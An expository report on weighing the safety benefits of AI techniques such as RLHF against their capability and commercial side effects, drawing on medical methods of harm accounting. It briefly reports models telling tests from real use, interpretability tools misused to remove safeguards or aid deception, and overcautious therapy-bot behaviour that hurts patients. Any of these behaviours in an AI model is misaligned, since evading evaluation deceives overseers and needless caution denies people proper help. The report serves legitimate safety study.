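# Net accounting for AI safety techniques that also advance capabilities

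## What it means for safety work to advance the risk it guards against

Net accounting for AI safety techniques means estimating both how much a piece of safety work lowers the risk from artificial intelligence and how much it raises that risk. It is necessary because much safety work does both. For example, a method that makes a model follow its users' instructions also gives the company that owns the model a product to sell, and the sales help pay for the next, stronger model.

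The standard case is InstructGPT. The AI company OpenAI had built GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training), by training it to predict the next word in text from the internet. Predicting text is a different task from helping a person, and GPT-3 often just continued the text when its users wanted help. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied with a mock quiz on socks and enlightenment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 further on the judgements of about 40 hired contractors to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, over a hundred times smaller, to those of the full GPT-3. The last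 stage of training for the large model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

This work succeeded at making the models safer. On tasks that required answering only from a supplied text, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked them to be respectful. The same improvements made the work a commercial success. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than training a larger model. They also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse.

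### Capability and safety

Capability means what an AI system can do across a wide range of tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) counts accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and sequential decision-making as general capabilities. In a second, looser sense, capability means what an ordinary user can get out of the system. GPT-3 could answer questions about code if the user worded the prompt carefully, while InstructGPT did so more reliably from a plain request. A safety technique can greatly change capability in this second sense while hardly affecting it in the first.

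In this report, safety means lower risk from AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control over a system) and disruption to society at large. A safety technique is any method, tool or body of research meant to reduce such risks. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make a system do what people intend.

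Making a model more capable can make it safer or more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a more intelligent model can avoid some accidents but can also do more deliberate damage. Being knowledgeable and quick-witted doesn't make people honest, and they see no reason to expect it to make machines honest.

### Three kinds of safety work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, teaches a system a goal that nobody can write down exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that it could work for Atari games and simulated robots. People chose the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the system learned a reward from their choices, with human feedback on fewer than 1% of its actions. The version for language models has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to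 about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Next, contractors rank the model's own answers to about 33,000 more prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model on about 31,000 prompts. The hope is that RLHF will help make more than chatbots safe, since several proposals for aligning systems more capable than humans use it as a component.

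Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. An evaluator might give a model biology problems to see whether it could help an attacker, or stage a situation in which the model could gain by lying. A test reduces risk only if a developer or regulator acts on the result. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons.

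Interpretability is the effort to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, instead of only watching its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is needed because designers specify how a neural network learns, but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability, which their survey covers, studies the network's internal computations and ties them to its behaviour. Researchers hope to use it to catch deception that a test of outputs would miss, to monitor models in use and to steer them. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered it an open question whether understanding a model makes it safer.

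### How safety work can add to risk

Safety work can add to risk in at least six ways. It can make AI systems more capable, increase their commercial value, give developers information that guides their work, attract talent and funding, create false reassurance, or do damage through the technique itself.

Technical gain is the most direct way for safety work to advance the risk it guards against. Some of the properties that safety researchers want consist partly of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, by matching its stated confidence to how often it is right, or by becoming more honest, and greater accuracy is greater capability. They see the same problem in training on users' preferences over everyday tasks, because users prefer smarter models. General capability gained as a side effect of safety work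 is called a capability externality. The term is neutral, since more capability can help safety as well as harm it.

A technique adds commercial value when it makes a model fit to sell, even if the model's underlying abilities don't change. Few businesses would pay for a chatbot that insults their customers. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that advance both, names RLHF as the most prominent alignment method that also improves capability, and lists product launches among the benefits of alignment work. Revenue from a product can pay for larger training runs, and a popular product can lead rivals to start developing AI too. People disagree sharply about how much of this to attribute to RLHF.

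Safety researchers can speed up developers by producing useful information, even if they don't build better models themselves. An evaluation that exposes a weakness also gives developers a score to improve. A small discovery about how models work may also have wide effects. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the phrase "let's think step by step". Users who added it to a prompt got better answers because the model wrote out its reasoning first. The post credits this trick with leading to reasoning models, which developers train to work that way. The trick did not come from safety research, so it illustrates how a small discovery can advance capabilities but doesn't prove that safety work has done so in this way. According to one reply to the post, capability researchers regard such wide effects as exceptions,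 and training on one kind of task usually does little for others unless the scale is very large.

The claim that safety work advances capabilities through talent and funding rests more on argument than on measurement. Safety and capability research require many of the same skills, and a person who learns to run experiments on the newest models for the sake of safety can take that experience to any employer. Funding matters because a laboratory that studies its own frontier models, the most capable of their day, must first raise the money to build them, whatever its motive. Anthropic, an AI laboratory, wrote in 2023 that the need to do safety research on frontier systems is a major reason it exists. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* contrasts this view with that of critics, who call it an excuse to build ever more capable AI for profit and status.

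False reassurance occurs when safety work leads people to trust a system more than they should, and so to release it earlier or give it more power. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that an incomplete reading of a model's internals could do this. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) could do the same if it measures the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers may miss a dangerous ability before release. Hendrycks and Mazeika treated false security as mainly a future worry because many companies in 2022 lacked any credible safety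 effort. That argument is weaker now, since in 2025 alone twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. People may also use a system more boldly because it really has become safer, which road safety researchers call risk compensation.

Direct harm is damage that a technique does apart from any effect on the pace of AI progress. In a mild example, InstructGPT, when told to be as biased as possible, wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size because it was better at following instructions. A more speculative example is that people could use interpretability tools to remove a model's safeguards or make it better at deceiving.

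Technical gain, commercial value, information, and talent and funding do harm mainly by bringing powerful systems closer, which leaves less time for protective work that cannot be sped up to match. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* lists two examples of such work: campaigning for a pause in AI development and building the technology to verify how others use their computing power. One objection, raised in a reply, is that better models would themselves do safety research, so a faster schedule need not mean less of it. This applies to research that AI systems can carry out, but much less to persuading a legislature. False reassurance and direct harm could make matters worse even if AI progress kept its present pace.

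### Externality and tax

An alignment tax is capability that a developer gives up for the sake of safety, and so runs in the opposite direction to a capability externality. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

If a model scores 70 on a set of general tests before safety training and 68 afterwards, the tax is 2 points. If it scores 73 afterwards, the tax is −3 points, and the training has made the model more capable as well as safer.

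In practice, safety techniques can raise or lower capabilities, and sometimes the same technique does both. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, began each prompt with fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Small models then wrote noticeably worse code. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code, which the researchers discuss as an alignment "bonus". On a test of language prediction, models of all sizes did slightly worse.

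A safety technique can lower a model's benchmark scores and still advance capabilities. RLHF at first lowered GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training. Raters preferred the RLHF model's answers to GPT-3's with or without this change. Judged by those benchmarks alone, the model would have seemed less capable, though customers found it more useful.

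The tax also affects whether developers use a technique. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that they are more likely to adopt a method that is simple to add and reduces performance only slightly. Safety researchers therefore have good reason to lower the tax, since a method can't protect anyone unless it is used. If they lower it below zero, developers would want the technique even if they cared nothing for safety. It will then spread quickly, and it may bring stronger systems sooner.

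### Who needs the account

The usual advice on this problem goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He argued that people should instead try to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and hastening protective ones. For AI, that means favouring work that improves safety more than a general rise in capability would have.

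The advice assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) shows how often informed people disagree about which are which. A missile shield may make a country readier to strike first, even though it looks purely defensive. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, because he argued that it would help against other dangers. A label such as "safety research" is no more dependable, so the effects have to be estimated in each case.

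A researcher needs that estimate when choosing between two projects, one of which would advance both safety and capabilities more than the other. A funder makes the same choice across many proposals and also has to ask whether the work would go ahead without the grant. A laboratory that sells AI systems has the hardest time being impartial, because it profits from the capability gains. All three want to know whether total risk is lower with the work than without it.

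Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report capability externalities alongside safety results, so that readers can see whether total risk has fallen. One participant in the LessWrong debate objects that most alignment work has some unwanted effect if it succeeds, so someone still has to weigh that effect against the benefit. This assessment also depends on what would have happened without the work. If another group would have found the same method a year later, only a year of the benefit and harm can be attributed to the work.

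### Why medicine has methods to offer

Doctors have long had to judge interventions that both help and harm the same patient. Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by medical care. De Kok's *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, an essay on the use of AI in healthcare, at first describes it as preventable injury. A reader objected that even properly performed care can cause harm, as when a needle leaves a bruise or chemotherapy makes hair fall out, and de Kok accepted the correction. In this wider sense the term doesn't imply carelessness, which makes it a fair model for safety research, because most of the effects described above would follow from work done well.

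Chemotherapy shows why the rule "first, do no harm" cannot forbid every ill effect. The drug that attacks the tumour also injures healthy tissue, and doctors cannot get one effect without the other. The drug is worth giving if patients fare better with it than without it. Medical researchers have had to develop ways of finding this out, including ways of counting harms that appear late or in an unexpected part of the body.

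The social critic Ivan Illich, as de Kok notes, extended the idea of iatrogenic harm beyond the patient to include medicine's effects on society, such as the poverty it can cause. AI safety work also has side effects on both the model it treats and society. The model may obey malicious users too well, and more powerful AI may arrive earlier, which affects people who never used that model. The effects on society are much harder to measure. A hospital can give a drug to half of its patients and compare them with the rest, but nobody can observe how AI would have developed without RLHF.

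## How medicine measures the harm done by treatment

Medical researchers count injuries in hospital records, subtract a drug's harms from its benefits, check whether a drug that improves a test result also keeps people alive, and compare total deaths with and without screening. Each method addresses a different question about harm, and AI safety researchers can borrow from each.

### Counting injuries in hospital records

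The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined how often hospital treatment injures people. For its first report, *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) randomly sampled about 31,000 records of patients hospitalized in 1984 at 51 hospitals in New York State. They counted an injury as an adverse event if it resulted from medical care rather than the patient's illness, and either lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

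Nurses and records analysts screened the records and passed about a quarter of them to doctors. Two doctors independently read each of these records and rated from 0 to 6 how confident they were that treatment had caused an injury. An injury counted as an adverse event if their ratings averaged 4 or more. The doctors also judged whether the care was negligent, meaning below the standard expected of doctors in that community.

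Treatment injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays. More than half of the injuries healed within a month, but 13.6% contributed to a death, or about 13,000 deaths across the state that year. Negligence accounted for 27.6% of the injuries. The rest included a stroke that a patient had during a justified and properly done X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Injury rates ranged from 0.6% among newborns to 16.1% in vascular surgery, but the share due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties, so vascular surgery apparently had more injuries because the work was riskier, not because the surgeons were more careless. In a companion paper, Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) found management errors in 58% of the injuries, about twice the share that involved negligence.

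It is hard to judge causes from a medical record. When a second team reviewed 318 of the records, the two reviews agreed about adverse events in 89% of cases and about negligence in 93%. The 93% is misleading because it consists mostly of records in which neither review found negligence. One review found negligence in 13 records and the other in 16, but they had only 4 of those records in common. Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence.

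More recent studies have found much higher rates of injury. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) covered 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of them. Doctors judged 22.7% of the events preventable. The rate is about six times that of the first study, at least partly because the first study used narrower criteria, as Fierce Healthcare pointed out. The new study also counted injuries that only called for extra monitoring or treatment. De Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008), in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, pooled eight studies and found a median rate of 9.2%, with 43.5% of events preventable. Duclos, Frits and Iannaccone (2024), in *Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings*, found adverse events in 38% of surgical patients and judged nearly 60% of the events potentially preventable.

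Anyone who counts the harms of AI safety work therefore needs a denominator and a fixed definition of harm. A list of cases in which safety training misfired does not give a rate unless the reader also knows how many cases the compiler examined. The definition has to be set before the count begins, because a looser one can make the count several times larger.

Brennan and colleagues also describe a problem that matters even more for AI. If a doctor accidentally punctured the lung of a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer and the patient died, the study would count this as a death from treatment, even if the patient had only hours or days to live. The reviewers did not estimate how much each injury had shortened the patient's life. An account of faster AI progress has to estimate how much sooner the systems arrived, because they would probably have arrived later anyway.

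### Subtracting harm from benefit

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets blood clots form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain can cause an ischaemic stroke, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply. The drug warfarin makes blood clot less easily, so it prevents some of these strokes but also causes some bleeding inside the skull. Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, put both effects into one unit:

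net clinical benefit = strokes prevented − w × brain bleeds caused

Both quantities are rates per 100 patients a year. The weight *w* expresses how bad a brain bleed is compared with a stroke. Singer and colleagues set it at 1.5 because bleeds tend to do more damage.

Azoulay, Dell’Aniello and colleagues (2012), in *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke*, applied the formula to 70,766 British patients. They matched each patient who had a stroke or a brain bleed with up to ten others of the same age and sex, and adjusted for other differences. Across the whole group, there were 2.00 strokes and 0.25 brain bleeds per 100 patients a year. Compared with patients who took no drug against clotting, those on warfarin had 0.65 times the risk of a stroke and 1.29 times the risk of a bleed. The sum is then:

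strokes prevented = 2.00 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.70

brain bleeds caused = 0.25 × (1.29 − 1) = 0.0725

net clinical benefit = 0.70 − 1.5 × 0.0725 = 0.59

After allowing for the bleeds, warfarin's net benefit was equivalent to preventing about six strokes a year among 1,000 patients. This is probably a slight underestimate, because half of the patients took warfarin at some point and the starting rate of 2.00 is therefore likely lower than the rate without any treatment.

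The result depends heavily on the dose. Doctors test how slowly a patient's blood clots and try to keep the result within a target range. Azoulay and colleagues calculated the net benefit for patients inside and above that range, using three different weights:

| Patients on warfarin | Strokes prevented | Brain bleeds caused | Net benefit, w = 1 | Net benefit, w = 1.5 | Net benefit, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
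| All | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Within target range | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Above target range | 0.36 | 0.56 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.77 |

The weight given to a bleed relative to a stroke hardly matters for most patients, but the conclusion for those above the range depends on it. At weights of 1 and 1.5, statistical uncertainty means the true effect on these patients could be zero or slightly positive, but at 2 the data show net harm. Data on strokes and bleeds cannot settle the weight, because it is a judgement about how bad each one is.

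An account of AI safety work needs a similar weight, for instance to compare fewer harmful answers from today's models with one month less to prepare for stronger ones. People will disagree about the weight, so whoever draws up the account should state it and show how the result changes under other weights.

The benefit also depends on the patient's risk before treatment. Singer and colleagues found a net benefit of about zero for patients at low risk of stroke and 2.22 per 100 patients a year for those at the highest risk. Likewise, a safety technique may prevent almost no harm when applied to models that could do little damage, even though it advances capabilities just as much.

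Doctors often turn such figures into a number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit. It is 1 divided by the reduction in risk. According to *Warfarin and atrial fibrillation*, clinical trials found that warfarin cut the risk of stroke by 2.7 percentage points a year in patients who had never had one and by 8.4 points in those who had. Doctors would therefore need to treat 37 patients in the first group (1 ÷ 0.027) or 12 in the second (1 ÷ 0.084) for a year to prevent one stroke.

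The number needed to harm works the same way. The British figures imply one extra brain bleed for about every 1,400 patients who take warfarin for a year, against one stroke prevented for every 143. The bleeding figure is very uncertain, because the data fit anything from one extra bleed in about 670 patients to none.

### When a drug fixes the symptom and kills the patient

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would save lives. Heart rhythm was a surrogate endpoint, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that mattered, survival.

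The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. Its investigators first confirmed that one of the study drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already worked, as judged by heart rhythm, in everyone who went on to receive it.

NEJM Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped treatment with both drugs early.

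Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal events, so watching for side effects would not have revealed the danger. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people, but they could be confident of the harm because patients had been randomly assigned to the drugs or placebo.

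Developers often judge AI safety techniques by surrogates too, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The trial's lesson is to measure at least one outcome the technique does not directly target. A developer who trains a model to refuse could also check whether attackers get what they want another way, and whether users trust the model with more than they should.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have also drawn too much from the trial by extending its result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Everyone in the trial had recently had a heart attack. Likewise, finding that a safety technique causes harm in one model or setting is only a reason to look for that harm in others.

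### Screening and deaths from all causes

Screening means testing people without symptoms to catch a disease early. It can harm them through overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have troubled the person. A slow-growing cancer in an 80-year-old may be one example. Neither doctor nor patient can tell that the cancer is harmless, so the patient usually has surgery, radiotherapy or drugs they didn't need. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing large groups of screened and unscreened people and finding that more cancers have been diagnosed in the screened group, even after many years.

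In 2012 an independent UK panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reviewed the evidence on breast screening. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women aged 50 to regular screening for 20 years would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer and lead to 129 overdiagnosed cancers, or three for each death prevented. The panel thought the programme worth continuing. It also estimated that the same overdiagnosed cancers made up about 11% of all cancers diagnosed over the long run and about 19% of those diagnosed during the years of screening.

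These figures leave out deaths that screening might cause in other ways, for instance through complications of unnecessary treatment. *About cancer screenings and saving lives* explains that counting deaths from all causes includes deaths from treatment and avoids arguments over what killed each patient. But any one cancer causes only a small share of all deaths, so even effective screening barely changes the total.

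This has led to a dispute over whether screening saves lives at all. Bretthauer and colleagues concluded that it does not, except perhaps for one kind of bowel examination. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* describes reductions in deaths from all causes as very rare or non-existent. *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials* counters that if screening reduces cancer deaths but does not extend life, it must increase deaths from something else, and researchers can look for that increase directly.

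Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019), in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, simulated trials to find how many people and how many years a trial would need to detect an effect on all deaths. As an illustration, suppose that a cancer kills 2% of unscreened people during a trial, that 10% die of any cause, and that screening prevents a fifth of the cancer deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 17,000 people in each group if it counted cancer deaths, and about 87,000 if it counted all deaths. If a smaller trial finds no fall in total deaths, that is therefore only weak evidence that screening doesn't work.

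An account of a safety technique should also aim for a total that includes harms elsewhere, such as those from a rival's model or from a stronger system two years later. But one technique's effect on the overall risk from AI will be far too small to observe among everything else that changes it. The total therefore has to be added up from separate estimates, and seeing no change in overall risk is not evidence that the technique did no harm.

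### One history and no control group

Direct harm is in some ways easier for AI researchers to measure than for doctors. Researchers can train two copies of a model, one with a safety technique and one without, and give both the same thousand prompts, whereas a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done without the treatment.

Acceleration can't be measured with such a comparison, because there is no second AI field that went without the technique. If a technique helps one company build a better product, its rivals can read the paper, hire the people who worked on it and raise money by pointing to the new market. Soon no unaffected company is left to serve as a control group. There is also no observed rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. A number needed to treat makes no sense for an intervention on the whole field at once.

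Reviewing patient records is the medical method closest to accounting for AI safety techniques. The New York doctors also had no control group. They read each patient's record and judged whether treatment had caused the harm. Judging whether RLHF brought forward the boom in chatbots is the same kind of work, but with much less evidence, since the doctors had seen many similar patients. Even so, the doctors often disagreed. People who draw up accounts for AI could copy their precautions by having several reviewers judge the causes independently, recording each reviewer's confidence and publishing how far they agree.

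### Early work on iatrogenic AI safety

In 2026 several researchers began to apply the idea of iatrogenic harm directly to AI safety. One of them, Fukui, is a forensic psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, some of whom learn to talk fluently about their faults without changing their behaviour. For *Alignment Backfire* (2026), Fukui ran 1,584 simulations of ten AI agents living together in a fictional residential facility. Over 15 rounds of conversation, events escalated from minor friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resisted. Some of the agents had an extra instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

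Fukui measured how badly each group fared with an index that rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective speech. When more agents had the safety instruction, the index fell by 1.8 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.8 in Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the instruction helped in eight and made no difference or did harm in the other eight.

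The Japanese result would be an important example of direct harm if it held up, but there are reasons for caution. Fukui varied the instructions given to finished models, not their training, so the experiment does not test RLHF. The Japanese effect was statistically much less certain than the English one, and it varied by model when the experiment was repeated with three model families. Software detected sexual and protective speech from lists of keywords, and private thoughts from brackets and asterisks, which writers may use differently in different languages. The paper is also inconsistent about whether agents in other languages received the safety instruction in English or in translation. If they received it in English, the language mismatch might itself have affected the results.

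Fukui also reports "dissociation" between what agents said and what they did in 15 of the 16 languages. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because a safety instruction that worked perfectly could also raise the dissociation index. The index rises when agents produce more protective speech and less sexual content, which is what the instruction asks for.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) goes further and argues that harm is built into alignment and is not just a side effect. The large improvement in English seems to count against this. Fukui answers that models can look healthier while they fragment internally, but the evidence for the fragmentation comes from the same dissociation index.

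*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), from the same research programme, is more cautious. It uses "iatrogenic" for any harm that grows with an intervention and is absent without it, and does not claim to identify the training step responsible. In its experiments, models that were more likely to report defects also raised more false alarms. The paper objects to calling this a trade-off, because both effects come from a single change in how readily a model reports problems. But warfarin also prevents strokes and causes bleeds through a single change in how blood clots, and doctors can still subtract the harm from the benefit.

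In an example closer to ordinary use, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested four models as therapists. In one treatment for trauma, patients deliberately relive a painful memory until it becomes less distressing. The models instead treated the memory as an emergency and tried to calm the patient down, which encourages the avoidance that the therapy is meant to end. In cases of imminent risk, three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for appropriate therapy, though most still scored highly for acknowledging the patient's feelings, which made warmth a poor surrogate for good care. Because finished models differ in much besides their safety training, these scores are better evidence that the care was poor than that safety training was the cause.

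The most ambitious attempt to measure such harm comes from Failure-First, a project that studies how AI systems fail under attack. Wedd, in *Iatrogenic Safety*, sorts the harms of safety work into four levels: direct harm, misplaced confidence in institutions, dependence on safety measures, and tests that miss the failures they are supposed to rule out. Failure-First's *The Therapeutic Index of AI Safety Interventions* then proposes a way to score them. In pharmacology, the therapeutic index is the dose that harms half of the subjects divided by the dose that helps half. The AI version is a different kind of ratio:

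index = reduction in harm ÷ total cost in harm

A score below 1 means the technique does more harm than good. The downsides are direct harm, false confidence, safety instructions that weaken in long conversations, published tests that help attackers, and cautious words that hide dangerous actions. Failure-First gives RLHF a score far above 1 for text chatbots but between 0.3 and 1.5 for robots, because a robot may give a warning and then take the dangerous action anyway.

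Failure-First calls these scores illustrative and accepts that nobody can yet calculate the index properly. It has designed an experiment that would turn a model's safety behaviour up and down like a dose, but had tried it only on synthetic data when it announced the work. It also acknowledges that it built its framework by searching for harmful effects and had not searched systematically for counterexamples, so the denominator is missing here too.

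Failure-First also counts Fukui's Japanese result twice, once as a negative benefit and once as a harm. It describes safety instructions as harmful in eight of Fukui's 16 languages, although those eight include languages in which the instructions made no difference. Its use of a ratio is also a problem, because a ratio doesn't show scale. A technique that prevents 200 injuries and causes 100 gets the same score as one that prevents two and causes one, although its net benefit is a hundred times as large. Net clinical benefit avoids this problem by subtracting harm from benefit.

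These papers count direct harm but not capability gain, which is their biggest gap for net accounting. The omission matters most for RLHF in text chatbots. Failure-First gives RLHF one of its best scores there, even though the technique helped turn GPT-3 into a product people wanted to buy.

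## How medicine traces chains of follow-on harm

A capability gain usually does harm only through a chain of later events. For example, a company builds a product on a published method, and the product attracts investment in stronger models. Doctors have studied such chains at least since Mold and Stein described them in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (1986). In a cascade effect, one event sets off a series of steps, each making the next seem unavoidable. It often starts with an unnecessary test or an unexpected result. *Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) adds that cascades continue because of the wish to avoid even the slightest risk of missing a deadly disease.

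### From a check-up to a heart catheter

Ganguli gives the example of a healthy 30-year-old man at an annual check-up. His doctor hears a heart murmur, probably a harmless one, and orders an ultrasound scan of the heart. The scan suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, so the man sees a heart specialist. He then goes into hospital, where doctors pass a thin tube into the right side of his heart to measure the pressure directly and find that it is normal.

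A cascade can also move from one organ to another when a scan rules out the suspected problem but finds a possible new one. *The $50 000 Physical* (Rothberg, 2014) describes a check-up at which a doctor felt the abdomen of Rothberg's father and suspected a bulge in the main artery. An ultrasound scan showed a normal artery but something suspicious in the pancreas. A CT scan then showed a normal pancreas but a spot on the liver that looked like cancer.

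A cascade can occur even when everyone acts reasonably. *When Numbers Lie* reports a case in which a faulty blood test made a patient's level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, look dangerously low. Doctors feared internal bleeding, so they gave a transfusion and urgently examined the gut with a camera, but found nothing. The report describes their actions as reasonable given what they knew, and recommends that laboratories automatically repeat tests that give such surprising results.

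### Asking doctors

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) sent 991 US internists (doctors who provide general care to adults) a questionnaire about incidental findings, which are results that call for action but are unrelated to the reason for the test. Of the 376 doctors whose replies they analysed, 99.4% had seen an incidental finding start a cascade.

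About 91% of the doctors had seen a cascade uncover something important that doctors could act on, and 94% had seen one that did not. About 31% saw a fruitless cascade at least monthly, while 15% saw a useful one that often. Most doctors (87%) said that cascades had harmed their patients, usually through worry, cost or the burden of treatment, and 16% reported physical harm. Harm was common even when a cascade found something important. In describing their most recent cascade, doctors reported harm to the patient or themselves in 82% of the cases that found something important and 87% of those that did not.

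The survey shows that doctors are familiar with cascades, but not how often a test causes one. Doctors are more likely to remember a test that led to an operation than the many that led to nothing.

### Comparing patients with and without the test

Insurance records also include tests that led to nothing further. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) used these records to study 110,183 older Americans without known heart disease who had cataract surgery. Routine electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, don't improve results when done before this low-risk operation, but 12,408 of the patients had one.

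The researchers counted the heart care that each patient received over 90 days. For patients without an ECG, they started counting 13 days before surgery, because that was the average gap between ECG and surgery in the other group. A team of doctors listed the tests, treatments, visits, hospital stays and new diagnoses that could plausibly follow from an abnormal ECG. The researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the groups in age, sex, other illnesses and several more characteristics.

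Patients who had an ECG later had 50.4 of the listed events per 100 people, compared with 37.0 for patients who did not have one. After adjustment, the difference was 10.9 events per 100, so attributing every later event to the ECG would overstate its effect more than fourfold. The difference fell to 5.1 after excluding heart tests done before surgery, which doctors might have ordered as part of the preparation.

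The extra events cost up to $565 per patient, or about $35 million a year across Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The ECGs themselves cost only $3.3 million. But each patient's total medical bills rose by $1,707, three times what the listed events can explain. Either the cascades included kinds of care that were not on the list, or the patients who had ECGs were sicker in ways the records didn't show. In the second case, the ECG may not have caused some of the 10.9 events either. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify which events the ECG led to.

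*Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach for three tests at annual check-ups. In the next 90 days, patients had 6.1 extra events per 100 people after an ECG and 5.4 after a urine test, but 1.0 fewer after a thyroid test. A normal thyroid result might have reassured doctors, or the patients who had the test might have needed less care to begin with. It is useful to include a test that should cause few cascades because a surprising result may reveal a flaw in the comparison.

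At check-ups, the extra events after an ECG cost only $9.62 per patient. Both the patients and the accounting differed from those in the cataract study. The check-up figure leaves out hospital stays and caps the largest bills, because a few very expensive patients can dominate an average. For all three tests together, the researchers estimated that extra hospital stays cost $41 per patient, but the data were consistent with anything from a saving of $50 to a cost of $132. AI research may have the same problem, since most follow-on papers change little and one large investment could outweigh them all.

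### Incidental findings on research scans

Research scans offer another way to study cascades, because researchers scan volunteers without suspecting any illness. For *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI* (2020), Richter, Sierocinski and colleagues followed 6,753 people in north-eastern Germany who had a health examination for research. Participants had 938 biopsies (removal of tissue to look for disease) in the two years before the examination and 1,333 in the two years after, which the paper reports as a 42.7% rise.

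Only half of the participants had an MRI scan, but all of them received blood and urine test results and grew older, so the whole rise shouldn't be attributed to the scans. Comparing people who learned of an MRI finding with those who didn't gives a better estimate. After adjustment for age, previous cancer, recent hospital stays and other factors, learning of an MRI finding was associated with 2.17 times as many biopsies, and learning of an abnormal laboratory result with 1.37 times as many.

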